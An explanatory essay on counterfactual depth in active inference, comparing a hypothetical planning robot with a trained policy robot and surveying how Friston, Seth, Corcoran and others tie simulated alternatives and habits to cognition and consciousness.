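# Habits, Planning and Counterfactual Depth: Does a Policy That No Longer Simulates Alternatives Still Count?

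## What planning, habits and counterfactual depth are

Counterfactual depth is the extent to which a system's internal model covers the outcomes of actions it could take but has not taken. The term is used in work on the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of living systems, and on active inference, the account of perception and decision built on that principle. Some theories in this tradition make counterfactual depth a condition of consciousness. Their implications are less clear for a system that no longer simulates its options because training has turned its planning into a fast learned response.

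Two hypothetical delivery robots serve the same town. Before every trip, the planning robot simulates routes on an internal map, compares the predicted arrival times and takes the best route. The policy robot uses a neural network trained on thousands of past decisions by a planner of the same design. The network takes the robot's position and destination as input and outputs a turn. So far, the two robots have always made the same choices. Then a bridge closes, and both robots receive the notice. The planning robot marks the bridge as impassable, simulates again and takes another route. The policy robot's network has no input for closures, so it outputs the usual turn and the robot drives up to the barrier.

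The bridge closure shows that the robots differ, but it is harder to say whether both were counterfactually deep before it. Only one robot was simulating alternatives then, but simulated alternatives had shaped every decision the other's network learned to copy. "Counterfactually deep" has at least five readings, which locate depth in present simulation, a standing capacity to simulate, stored information about alternatives, a policy's history, or its behaviour. The robots are alike on some readings and different on others. The choice of reading matters if consciousness depends on counterfactual depth. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, ties consciousness to inference about the consequences of what one could do, while *Conscious active inference I* identifies conscious agents more narrowly, as those that rapidly simulate possible futures to select a plan.

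### Models, plans and rollouts

A generative model is a system's internal probabilistic model of how hidden causes, including its own actions, produce what it senses. In most simulations it has two main parts. One gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. For example, it might give the probability that a robot's camera shows a kerb when the robot is at the corner of Mill Lane. The other gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), a study of simulated agents in small mazes, stores this second part as one table per action. So the model contains counterfactual information before any planning starts, because the table for turning left has an entry for Mill Lane even if the robot has always turned right there.

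The agent's model of the world that produces its observations can also be wrong, and simulation helps only as far as the model is accurate. A planning robot that missed the closure notice would simulate a smooth crossing and end up at the same barrier as the policy robot.

A plan is a sequence of future actions, such as "left, straight on, straight on, right, stop". A policy maps the current state or observation to an action, for example "at Mill Lane, facing north, turn left". However, active inference papers mostly use the word "policy" for the sequence, as Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) point out in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, "policy" means the mapping, and a few recent active inference papers have moved towards that usage. "Policy selection" in a paper by Friston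 usually means choosing among plans.

A rollout is a simulated course of events under a candidate plan, computed before acting. In the procedure Murray-Smith and colleagues describe, the agent starts from its beliefs about the present state. For each action it could take next, it uses its model to predict and score the states that would follow. It repeats this for the actions available in each of those states, up to a fixed horizon. It then averages the scores of all the futures that begin with the same immediate action, converts the averages into probabilities, and uses these to sample an action, which it performs. It updates its beliefs with a new observation and starts the cycle again. Such an agent is always running "what if?" simulations, so a system that runs none is an awkward case for theories built on this procedure.

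Rollouts can also cover the agent's own future beliefs. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a three-armed gambling machine. Either the left or the right arm pays out, and the player cannot switch after picking one of them. The middle arm pays nothing but shows which side pays. An agent that predicts only its winnings from a fixed sequence of moves has no reason to pull the middle arm, but one that simulates what it would believe after pulling it can work out that its next choice would then be safe.

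### Expected free energy

To prefer the middle arm, an agent needs a way of scoring plans that gives credit for information as well as for winnings. In active inference that score is expected free energy. It combines how far a plan's predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones with how much uncertainty the plan would leave, and lower is better. For one future time step:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,Q(s\mid\pi)\;\|\;P^{*}(s)\,\big]}_{\text{risk}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\,H[P(o\mid s)]\,\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

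Here π is the plan, s a hidden state and o an observation. Q(s|π) is the distribution of states the agent predicts under the plan, and P*(s) is the distribution it prefers. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ambiguity term is high when a plan leads to states where the sensors give little information. Some versions, including the one in *Active inference for action-unaware agents*, also subtract a term for how much the agent expects to learn about the model itself.

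Suppose the planning robot's preferences assign 95 percent probability to arriving on time and 5 percent to arriving late. A route that it expects to be on time 90 percent of the time has a risk of about 0.02, while a route with even odds of being on time has a risk of about 0.83. If the two are equally ambiguous, the first scores better, but the robot won't always take it, because it turns the scores into probabilities. A precision parameter sets how sharply those probabilities favour the better route. The robot takes the better route about 69 percent of the time at a precision of 1 and about 98 percent of the time at a precision of 5.

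### Habits and goal-directed action

A habit is a learned tendency to act in a given way in a given state without evaluating outcomes on that occasion. The person may have evaluated them earlier. For example, someone who takes the same road home every evening may have compared routes carefully in the first week.

A habit can also be far-sighted. In *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, a survey of active inference with deep neural networks, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) describe how to train a habit policy on expected free energy summed over many future steps. Each update adds the present step's score to an estimated score for all later steps, so distant consequences gradually shape the response, and the agent needs only its current state to choose an action. They add that such a policy can be optimal while the environment's sources of uncertainty stay the same,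 but can fall short in environments with many rare, unexpected events like the bridge closure.

Goal-directed action is action that an agent selects because it predicts an outcome it currently wants. Psychologists test for it in animals with outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unattractive and see whether the animal immediately stops working for it. A cancelled order is the equivalent test for the robots. The trip no longer scores well in the planning robot's simulations, so the robot stays in the depot. A policy robot with no input for cancellations drives to the house anyway. Its behaviour on ordinary days still looks purposeful, and in one sense it is, since training selected the responses that got parcels delivered. But its behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the parcel today.

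### What simulation costs

The main reason to replace rollouts with a trained network is that the network needs much less computation per decision. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) gives the general rule that the number of plans is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of steps. If the planning robot has four actions and looks five steps ahead, it has 4^5 = 1,024 plans to consider. Because the town is unpredictable, the robot samples ten futures for each plan, which makes 10,240 rollouts. Each rollout has five steps, so a single decision takes 51,200 simulated transitions. The policy robot makes the same decision with one pass through its network.

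The units differ, since a pass through a large network can take far more computation than one step on a simple map. But if each simulated transition is itself a pass through a learned model of similar size, the ratio is about 51,200 to one. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), a theoretical paper on control with learned world models, compares one pass with thousands of model evaluations per step. The ratio grows quickly with the horizon, since at ten steps the robot would have 1,048,576 plans.

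Planning can take less computation than this. Many of the 1,024 plans begin with the same actions, and sharing the simulations of those actions reduces the number of transitions from 51,200 to 13,640. Friston and colleagues abandon any branch whose probability falls below a threshold, such as one in sixteen. *AXIOM* (2025), a system that learns simple video games, evaluates only a sample of plans and simulates each one several times.

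Dynamic programming saves the most computation. It works backwards from the last step, so it never has to list whole plans. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) reports that, when the agent can observe its state fully, the computation grows in proportion to states × actions × steps, compared with states × actions^steps for the classical method. For the planning robot in a town of 100 locations, the first product is 2,000 and the second is 102,400. So the exponential growth comes from one way of planning, and an agent without a trained network can use a faster one.

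### Direct and amortized optimization

Amortization, a term borrowed from accounting, means doing computation in advance by training a function to output directly what an agent would otherwise work out afresh each time. If the engineers trained the policy robot on 100,000 of the planner's decisions, producing those decisions took 5.12 billion simulated transitions. Leaving aside the computation used to train the network, the policy robot will have saved that many transitions after about another 100,000 trips' worth of decisions.

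Beren Millidge's AI safety essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A direct optimizer builds and compares options for the situation in front of it, as a program does when it searches a tree of possible moves, and more time lets it search further. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from situations to solutions, which it applies to each new situation. Given unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best answer to the problem. An amortized one would find the best guess that its training data support, which may not be the best answer.

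Their behaviour in unfamiliar situations differs for the same reason. A direct optimizer can act in ways entirely unlike anything it has done before if its model and search lead it there. An amortized one depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and Millidge doubts that present neural networks generalize reliably far outside their training data. His example is chess, where a search program needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but a purely amortized player would have to see millions of games. Amortized optimizers usually do somewhat worse even in familiar situations. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge's doctoral thesis, notes that amortized estimates are in general worse than those computed case by case.

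Amortizing an active inference planner poses a further problem, because the value of looking for information depends on what the agent is unsure of. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* argues that information-seeking actions therefore cannot come from optimizing a value function of states alone. A network that took only the robot's best guess at its position would lose the planner's information-seeking behaviour, so it would presumably need the robot's uncertainty as an input too.

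Perception can also be amortized, but this doesn't determine whether an agent plans. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe agents that use a trained network to infer the hidden state from an image. Such an agent may recognise the street in one pass and then simulate many routes from it. The policy robot is a problem case because it has amortized the choice of action.

### Degrees of amortization

Few real systems rely only on planning or only on habit. Millidge's example of a hybrid is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose core is a direct search guided by trained networks that suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position is. He thinks people are hybrids too, acting out of habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and planning when something is new and matters to them. Unlike most current programs, people seem able to shift between the two as needed.

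An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020), allows for more of these mixtures. It sorts algorithms by whether they compute a plan or a policy, and by whether they do so afresh for each state ("iterative" inference, roughly Millidge's direct optimization) or through a learned function. Standard planners compute plans afresh, and standard model-free reinforcement learning learns a policy in advance. The other two combinations are computing a policy for the present state only, perhaps by refining a learned one, and learning a function that outputs a whole sequence of actions at once. The paper compares such sequences to the fixed action patterns of animals.

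It helps to ask of any system what it computes now, what it computed earlier and stored, and how general the stored result is.

| System | Computed at the moment of choice | Computed earlier and stored | Where the stored result applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive planner | Rollouts of every plan | The generative model | Any goal or change the model can represent |
| Sampling planner, as in *AXIOM* | Rollouts of some plans | The model, and a running estimate of which actions scored well | The estimate: decisions close to the recent ones |
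| Search guided by networks | Rollouts of promising branches | The model, a policy and value estimates | The networks: situations like those in training |
| Learned action values | A comparison of stored scores | A score for each action in each state | The preferences and surroundings behind the scores |
| Trained policy | One pass, giving an action | A mapping from states to actions | Situations like those in training |
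| Amortized plan | One pass, giving a sequence | A mapping from states to sequences | The same, as long as nothing changes midway |

Learned action values are the hardest case for anyone who wants a sharp line between planning and habit. A system that uses them stores a number for turning left and a number for turning right, and compares them before it moves. It evaluates alternatives at the moment of choice but doesn't simulate events. The number for turning left is only an estimate of how well things would turn out on balance, with no information about which streets would come next. Dynamic programming also blurs the line. A planner that works backwards from the last step produces a table of the best action for every location at every time. Recomputing that table tomorrow would count as planning, while saving it and looking up the answer would count as using a policy, even though the entries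 are the same.

How general the stored policy is can matter as much as whether the robot runs rollouts. Suppose the engineers retrain the policy robot on a million invented towns with random closures, giving the network the street map and a list of closed roads as inputs. When the bridge closes, the network may well output the detour in one pass, without a rollout, even though its training never included this town or this closure. Telling the two robots apart again would require a kind of change that the training left out, such as a ferry that runs only at high tide, and the planning robot would have the advantage only if its model could represent ferries.

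## What theories of counterfactual depth require of a system

The retrained network finds the same detour a planner would, but without comparing routes. Whether it has counterfactual depth depends on how researchers define the term, and they use it for different purposes. Friston uses it to say which systems are conscious. Others use it to distinguish cognition from simpler kinds of regulation, or to explain why a tomato looks like a solid object.

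### Thick models and simulated futures

According to the free energy principle, any system that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states, which Friston describes as minimising surprise. Surprise measures how improbable a system's sensory states are, given the kind of system it is, so a fish on dry land is in a very surprising state. Friston treats minimising surprise as a form of inference. By that standard, both viruses and natural selection make inferences. He doesn't want to call either of them conscious, so he has to say what else consciousness requires.

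His answer starts from action, whose consequences come later, so a system can infer them only if its model extends into the future. He uses "temporal thickness", more commonly called temporal depth, for how far a generative model reaches into the future and past. Temporal depth brings counterfactual depth with it, because the number of possible outcomes grows the further ahead the model reaches. An agent with such a model can act to reduce the surprise it expects, while a virus can reduce only present surprise.

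Several of Friston's statements require only that a system have a certain kind of model. He describes agents as systems that have evolved thick models, and says that moving creatures are self-conscious if and only if they model the consequences of their actions. Other statements describe something the system does. The essay opens by treating consciousness as a process, like the weather, and later ties it to selection inside a system that can "simulate multiple futures" and take the action with the least surprising outcome. But "can" leaves it unclear whether the system must be simulating now.

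He suggests that the depth of our models rises and falls over the day, and that we lose consciousness when they become as thin as a virus's. But someone in dreamless sleep presumably keeps nearly all the neural connections that store what they know about the results of their actions. If so, storing a deep model isn't enough for consciousness. The sleeper is neither using the model nor ready to use it, and because both are lost at once, we can't tell from sleep which one matters.

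Friston also gives a rule of thumb based on behaviour alone, which is that a system with a thick model goes a long time before returning to the same state. His examples are his coffee in the park every morning and midnight mass every Christmas. A virus has no such routines. But by this test, the policy robot would appear to have a thick model if its network took the date as an input and had learned a different round for each season.

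### Alternatives that training eliminated

Viruses are well adapted because less well-adapted viruses left fewer descendants. Alternatives therefore helped make them what they are, but each alternative was a real virus in a real host. For Friston, the key difference between evolution and a conscious agent is where selection takes place. In a conscious agent, it takes place among possible futures within one system, rather than among competing systems in the here and now.

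A trained policy can fall on either side of this line, depending on how it was trained. If the engineers had built thousands of robots with random networks, sent them all out, and copied the ones that delivered on time, the surviving network would have the same kind of history as a virus. In fact they trained the network on a planner's decisions, so the rejected alternatives were simulated inside a single system, but that system was the planner, not the network. If the planning robot instead trained a network on its own past decisions and then used it to drive, the system that simulated the alternatives would also be the one that now acts.

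The three histories could in principle end in identical networks. Friston's argument about viruses applies only to the first, because it is the only one in which selection worked entirely through real trials. So the virus case doesn't show that past simulation is irrelevant. That doesn't help the policy robot much, though, since Friston also requires a system to be able to simulate, and the policy robot can't. The robot that trained its own network can still simulate, provided nobody has removed its planner.

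### Three creatures and a footnote

In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) give a more detailed account of what a deep system does. They want to separate cognition from the flexible behaviour that even bacteria show. They describe three imaginary creatures, each loosely based on the bacterium *E. coli*.

The first has a minimal model. It expects to be surrounded by nutrients, and it can either keep swimming or tumble and set off in a random direction. It swims on if the mismatch between expected and sensed nutrients is shrinking, and tumbles if it is growing. It can't tell a real decline from a momentary dip, so it may tumble out of a rich patch by mistake.

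A hierarchical model gives the second creature a sense of slower changes. It lives in a fluid that thickens in the cold at night, which makes swimming harder. With an internal clock, it learns that one part of its cycle always takes more energy, and it moves its strenuous activities to the warmer hours. It now acts ahead of events, but by routine. On an unusually cold morning it still starts up at the normal time, and if someone moved it from a European winter to an Australasian summer, it would need a long time to adjust.

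The third creature has a counterfactual model. Suppose strong sunlight dries up nutrients. Before tumbling, this creature simulates what it would sense afterward in a sunny world and in a shady one, and judges which is more like the world it is in. If it picks the sunny one, it stays in the shade and tumbles only when food has nearly run out. It can also look back at a bad decision and work out what another choice would have led to, or act just to find out which world it is in. Corcoran and colleagues say that such an agent explicitly predicts and evaluates the consequences of its plans, and place the start of cognition between the second creature and the third.

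All this simulation takes time and energy. In a footnote, Corcoran and colleagues list ways to reduce that demand, and one is to turn behaviour into habit when conditions are stable and predictable. A creature acting from habit isn't evaluating anything, but it can still qualify as cognitive, because they grant cognition to systems *capable* of detached, counterfactual representation, and a creature can keep that capability while it acts from habit. This fits well with an earlier account they build on. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) puts reflexes, habits and goal-directed actions in one hierarchy, where the higher levels set the context for the lower ones, so that a habit is one part of a creature that can also plan.

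The footnote therefore gives the policy robot less help than it seems to. Imagine that the engineers install a copy of its network in the planning robot, which then drives by the network on ordinary days and plans only when a notice arrives. That robot has formed a habit in the footnote's sense. If the engineers delete its planner one night, it will drive exactly as before on the next ordinary day, but it will have lost what the criterion asks for. The policy robot has been in that position from the start. (The criterion covers biological systems, so applying it to robots at all is an extension.)

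### Is acting ahead of time enough?

Critics who also work with the free energy principle think this requirement for cognition is too strict. On their view, the second creature already has cognition because it has allostatic control, meaning it regulates itself ahead of need and accepts a disadvantage now to avoid a greater one later. They argue that a creature that learns, remembers and makes decisions shouldn't also have to imagine alternative futures to count as cognitive.

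One of the critics' examples is real *E. coli*. When an animal swallows the bacteria, they first become warmer and then run out of oxygen. Biologists warmed *E. coli* from 25 to 37 °C in a bioreactor and found that the bacteria turned down their oxygen-based metabolism before the oxygen fell. When the biologists let the bacteria evolve in an environment where warming came before a rise in oxygen, the response faded. The response therefore reflected the usual order of events in the bacteria's surroundings and wasn't a fixed by-product of heat. The critics describe this as reducing expected free energy, since the bacteria accept an early disadvantage to avoid a worse state later.

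The experiment is good evidence of anticipation, but Corcoran and colleagues can accept it without changing their view, since their second creature anticipates too. No single bacterium compared turning down its metabolism with leaving it alone. Selection built in the response over generations, and removing it took further generations, much as the policy robot needs retraining before it can handle a closed bridge. The critics also cite simulated bacteria that learned best when they balanced feeding with exploration by minimising expected free energy. Those agents were programmed to plan in a simple way, so they don't show that real bacteria reach the same balance without planning.

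The remaining dispute is partly about how to use the word "cognition". It still matters for compiled policies, because if anticipation is enough for cognition, the policy robot could have it without being able to simulate. Corcoran and colleagues set a stricter rule for evidence, which is that one shouldn't credit a creature with cognition when a simpler mechanism explains its behaviour. They also allow that they may be wrong, and that cognition may shade gradually into simpler regulation.

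### Counterfactual richness in perception

A person looking at a tomato sees only the front, but it looks like a solid object with a back. Seth (2014), in *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies*, explains this "perceptual presence" by proposing that the brain's generative model covers how sensory input would change under a broad range of possible actions, even if the person performs none of them. In this account, an object seems more real when the model covers a wider range.

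Seth's test case is synaesthesia, in which, for example, a printed letter makes someone see a colour that isn't on the page. The colour can be vivid, but it doesn't seem to be part of the world. Seth proposes that this is because the brain's model underlying the colour is counterfactually poor. Walking round a real tomato changes the view in regular ways that the brain can learn, but the synaesthetic colour has few such regularities.

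The tomato looks solid even to someone sitting still with no plans for it, so the theory requires a model of what actions would do, but it doesn't require the perceiver to compare plans or choose one. It is less clear whether the brain must compute the alternatives each time. *Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models* (Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2014) describes the brain in Seth's theory as predicting the results of possible actions, using models that encode what it learned earlier. That description suggests both an activity and a store of knowledge, while Seth's own definition is about what the model encodes.

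Friston's agent uses its predictions to select an action, while Seth's perceiver may never act on them. This difference is clearer than the one Friston suggests, which is that Seth may be using "counterfactual" for rival hypotheses about the present, while Friston uses it only for what has not yet happened. Friston's distinction doesn't quite fit, because Seth's models do concern the effects of actions.

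A clear blue sky is a problem for the proposal because it looks perfectly real, although one can do little to change how it looks. Seth has since accepted that his first account blurred the distinction between looking like an object and seeming present. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, doubts that mastery of how sensations change with movement lies only in the head. If part of it lies in the world, a search through a brain or a network for stored counterfactual knowledge could miss some of what makes the system skilful.

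### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) explicitly discuss trained policies in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, where they sort behaviour into three kinds. They started from an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish learned to play the video game Pong. The experimenters had described the behaviour as sentient, and other researchers had objected.

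Reactive behaviour, in their terms, involves no anticipation of what an action will lead the system to sense. A thermostat is reactive. So is an agent that looks up the value of each action in a table and takes the highest, and more generally any agent that runs on a state-action policy. Sentient behaviour comes from planning with a model that has counterfactual depth, which they define as beliefs about the future sensory consequences of action. Insects might manage this. Intentional behaviour, which mammals might show, adds a goal that may be many steps away. The agent works backwards from the goal to find which actions would make it unreachable, and penalises them. The last two kinds differ by one term in the probability of an action *u*:

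$$P(u)=\sigma(-G)\;\;\text{(sentient)} \qquad\qquad P(u)=\sigma(-G-H)\;\;\text{(intentional)}$$

G is expected free energy, H is the penalty for actions that make the goal unreachable, and σ turns the scores into probabilities. Friston and colleagues conclude from their simulations that the cultured neurons may be sentient in this sense but not intentional.

The policy robot is plainly reactive on this scheme, even if its training took distant consequences into account. The classification depends on how a system arrives at an action, so two systems that behave identically can be classified differently. A planner that works backwards from its goal counts as intentional, but once it only looks up the actions it saved, it counts as reactive, like the thermostat.

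One of their examples of a reactive method, KL control, doesn't fit the definition well. KL control picks the action whose anticipated states come closest to the preferred ones, in cases where the agent is certain of its present state. An agent that uses it does anticipate the results of its actions, but it doesn't allow for uncertainty about what it will observe. If KL control is reactive, a planning robot that always knew exactly where it was might be reactive too, despite its thousands of rollouts. The written definition, which is based on anticipating consequences, seems the better guide.

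"Sentient" here is a technical label. Friston and colleagues leave open whether the same mathematics could account for felt experience.

### A minimal theory of consciousness

In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) looked at what existing models of conscious perception, emotion and self-awareness have in common, rather than starting from a definition. They wanted to know what makes some of a brain's beliefs about the world conscious and others unconscious. In these models, the beliefs that best match conscious experience are those that drive the choice of what to report.

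They infer from this that a conscious belief must change slowly enough to be available when the agent selects among alternative plans, and must be precise enough to tell one possible state of the world from another. They add that the belief only needs the capacity to inform a selection, even if it is never used in one. So a person can be conscious of a humming fridge without deciding anything about it, as long as the hum could affect a decision.

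Friston, Seth, Corcoran and Hohwy all co-wrote this paper, so its wording may be the closest thing the field has to an agreed position. But the wording varies, and in a later passage Whyte and colleagues write that to perceive consciously is to *employ* settings characteristic of counterfactual selection, which sounds more like an activity than a capacity.

Whyte and colleagues apply their criterion to beliefs, whereas Friston's essay classifies systems. A belief can have the capacity to inform counterfactual selection only if the system has some way to make such a selection. The policy robot's network gives each possible turn a probability, but it has no generative model to predict what would follow each one, so the robot would fail if the criterion were applied strictly. However, Whyte and colleagues call the criterion necessary and sufficient only in humans and in animals with similar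 brains, and they are agnostic about very different systems.

### Five readings of "counterfactually deep"

These texts support at least five ways of understanding the term, some much better than others.

On the **occurrent reading**, a system is counterfactually deep only while it is simulating the outcomes of at least two actions and basing its choice on a comparison of them. The planning robot is deep while it picks a route and stops being deep once it sets off. *Conscious active inference I* fits this reading best, because its agents rapidly simulate possible futures. Friston's description of consciousness as a process also supports it.

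The **capacity reading** requires a system to have a model and working machinery for simulating alternatives, whether or not it is using them now. The right prompt must be enough to start a simulation, without further training or new parts. Otherwise any computer would qualify, since someone could install a planner on it. This reading has the most support in the texts. It matches Corcoran and colleagues' criterion for cognition and is the most natural interpretation of Friston's "can simulate". The minimal theory applies the same idea to single beliefs.

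A system is deep on the **encoded reading** if its policy carries recoverable information about the outcomes of alternative actions, even if the system never simulates those actions. The information must be recoverable from the system itself. Someone who knows the town could infer from the network's preference for turning left at Mill Lane that turning right is slower, but most of that information would come from their knowledge of the town. A fair test would be to recover a particular outcome, such as the fact that a right turn leads to the market square. Seth's theory is the closest to this reading, though it concerns perceptual models rather than policies.

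On the **historical reading**, which none of the texts states, a system is deep if its policy came from a process that simulated alternatives. Friston treats where selection happens as important, and the footnote on habits describes behaviour with this sort of origin, but in both cases the agent qualifies because of what it can still do. The reading is worth keeping because it reflects the natural thought that the policy robot's skill comes from real planning. Oddly, it implies that two identical networks could differ in depth because one copied a planner and the other performed best among random networks.

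The **behavioural reading** counts a system as deep if it chooses as a planner would across a wide enough range of situations. The range has to be fixed in advance, or a defender could drop any case the system fails. Friston's remark about long intervals and the critics' use of anticipation in bacteria give this reading some support. Pezzulo and colleagues likewise report that, in practice, researchers call behaviour goal-directed if, and only if, it responds to changes in the reward an action brings. Corcoran and colleagues propose a strict rule of evidence that counts against this reading.

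The readings give different verdicts on the robots and the virus:

| Reading | Planning robot, choosing a route | Planning robot, following the route | Policy robot | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrent | Deep | Not deep | Not deep | Not deep |
| Capacity | Deep | Deep | Not deep | Not deep |
| Encoded | Deep | Deep | Depends on what its network contains | No sign of it |
| Historical | Deep once it has made a choice | Deep | Deep | Not deep |
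| Behavioural | Deep | Deep | Deep on ordinary days only | Not deep |

The policy robot's column is the only one where the answer depends on facts about the network that nobody could learn from its design. Applying the encoded reading would require inspecting the network, and applying the behavioural reading would require deciding how many closed bridges to include.

### Depth and consciousness as separate claims

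Each of these readings has implications for consciousness only when combined with at least one of two further premises. The necessity premise is that only counterfactually deep systems are conscious, and the sufficiency premise is that all such systems are. A person can accept either premise without the other.

Friston appears to hold both, since he writes that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future". He is tentative, and ends by saying it remains to be seen whether the distinction is useful. Whyte and colleagues also hold both, but they apply them to beliefs, and only in humans and similar animals. Corcoran and colleagues hold neither in their paper, which is about cognition.

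Together, the necessity premise and the capacity reading imply that the policy robot isn't conscious. On the historical reading, the same premise leaves the question open, because the robot meets the necessary condition but may lack something else that consciousness requires. The sufficiency premise is riskier. Combined with the occurrent reading, it implies that the planning robot is conscious every time it compares routes, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the premise. A defender could require more than counterfactual depth, and Friston does say that self-consciousness also needs a model that distinguishes self from other.

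Synaesthesia is a problem for the necessity premise if depth means the kind of richness Seth describes. Synaesthetic colours are vivid conscious experiences, but on his theory the models behind them are counterfactually poor. So a rich model of what actions would do may be necessary for things to look real, but not for experiencing them. Someone could reply that a poor model still has some depth, or that the premise is about whole systems and people with synaesthesia have plenty of depth elsewhere. The second reply is stronger, but accepting it means no longer explaining any particular experience by the depth of the model behind it.

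An argument can easily fail by changing readings of "counterfactually deep" partway through. One might argue that the policy robot is counterfactually deep because a planner's simulations shaped it, that counterfactually deep systems are conscious according to Friston, and that the robot is therefore conscious. The first step uses the historical reading, but Friston's claim is about systems that can simulate futures for themselves. The opposite argument can fail in the same way. The robot's network may contain information about the other roads even though the robot simulates nothing as it turns into Mill Lane.

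## How habits form and compete with plans in active inference

Like the policy robot's network, a habit produces an action without weighing its outcome. But in the best-known model of habit in active inference, planning continues alongside the habit. In *Active inference and learning*, Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) gave a simulated rat ten plans and one habit, which all competed for control of each choice. Whether the rat is counterfactually deep while the habit is in control depends on what that competition computes.

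### History against expected outcomes

Before the agent has observed anything on a given occasion, it assigns each option a prior probability:

$$P(\pi)=\sigma(\ln E-\gamma G)$$

Here E reflects how often the agent has used the option before, G is the option's expected free energy, γ is the precision parameter, and σ is the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities. An option can therefore become likely because it is expected to lead to a good outcome or because the agent has used it often.

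Suppose the planning robot is choosing between route A, with a G of 2, and the less promising route B, with a G of 4, at a precision of 1. If the robot has used the routes equally often, it takes A with a probability of 0.88. If it has used B 20 times as often as A, the odds on B are 20 times higher, and the probability of B becomes

$$\frac{20\,e^{-4}}{e^{-2}+20\,e^{-4}}\approx 0.73$$

So the robot usually takes the route that it predicts will be worse, but its predictions still affect the choice. If roadworks raised B's G from 4 to 10, the probability of B would fall below 1 percent even with the same history. Higher precision also weakens the habit's influence. At a precision of 2, with the original scores, the robot takes B only 27 percent of the time. At a precision of 1, the two routes are equally likely if the robot has used B about 7 times as often as A. At a precision of 2, it must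 have used B about 55 times as often.

*A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation* (Chen, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2020) explains how E changes. The agent keeps a count for each option and, after each trial, adds the probability that it was following that option. The formula then uses an average log probability, which exaggerates differences between small counts. The figure of 0.73 leaves out this effect because it treats E as a ratio of probabilities. Raw counts of 20 and 1 would give B a probability of 0.82, and counts of 200 and 10 would give 0.74.

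Once the agent starts observing the results of its actions, a third score comes in:

$$P(\pi\mid \text{observations})=\sigma(\ln E-F-\gamma G)$$

Active inference treats choosing as a kind of inference, in which the agent works out what it is doing partly from its own behaviour. F measures how badly each option accounts for what the agent has seen. An F that is lower by 3 favours an option about as much as having been chosen 20 times as often as the alternative, because ln 20 is about 3.

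### A habit copied from planned behaviour

The rat's ten plans are short sequences, such as "go to the cue, then go left". The eleventh option maps each state to the next one, regardless of the time or what came before. This makes it a policy in the reinforcement learning sense.

The rat learns its habit by keeping a tally of its own transitions between states, which at first covers every move the maze allows. After each trial, it works out which states it passed through and adds to the matching entries, so the moves it repeats come to dominate. By the end of a trial it usually knows which side the food was on, even if it didn't know at the start, so it can update the right entries.

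A habit can beat a plan that prescribes exactly the same moves, and repetition is not the only reason. Suppose the rat is at the cue after its first move. Under the plan, it might have come from the centre or already been at the cue, because "go to the cue" gives the same result from either place. The habit's tally makes it almost certain that the rat came from the centre. The habit therefore explains the same behaviour more precisely, which gives it a lower F.

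### Habits in a T-maze

The rat starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze with food in the left or right arm. A cue in the lower arm shows which arm has the food. The rat has two moves and can't leave the left or right arm after entering it. If it picks the correct arm, it gets the food 98 percent of the time.

Friston and colleagues first ran 32 trials without the habit, keeping the food on the same side after the first few. For about 20 trials the rat checked the cue before fetching the food. Then it began going straight to the food. It was still planning every choice but had become confident about where the food was, so its behavior only looked like a habit. In another run without the habit, the food changed sides after 32 trials. The rat was still planning, but from out-of-date beliefs, so it went to the wrong arm four times before it returned to checking the cue.

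Next, Friston and colleagues let the habit develop over 64 trials with the food always on one side. The habit gradually took over. It included an unnecessary visit to the cue, because the rat had learned the habit while it still thought the food was equally likely to be on either side. Once the habit was in control, the rat had no chance to discover the more direct route.

At trial 48 the experimenters devalued the food by changing the rat's preferences so that it preferred the neutral outcome. The rat kept going for the food, and each repetition strengthened the habit. In a second version they made the same change after trial 16, before the habit was fully established. This time the rat switched immediately, before it had encountered the devalued food, and later formed a new habit that suited its new preferences. Psychologists look for the same contrast in outcome devaluation.

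The habit's self-strengthening matters for the historical reading. The first entries in its tally came from planned behaviour, but after trial 48 the rat was mostly copying its own habit. If the rat carried on for thousands of trials, planning would account for only a tiny part of the tally.

In a final simulation, the food changed sides at random from trial to trial. After about 16 trials, the rat had formed a habit of going from the centre to the cue and from there to the correct arm, so a habit can include looking for information. Friston and colleagues also computed the best policy by dynamic programming, which assumes that the rat always knows its state. That policy sends the rat straight to the food, which doesn't work if the rat doesn't know where the food is. When they gave the rat the food's location at the starting point, the two approaches produced the same result.

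### Planning continues when the habit wins

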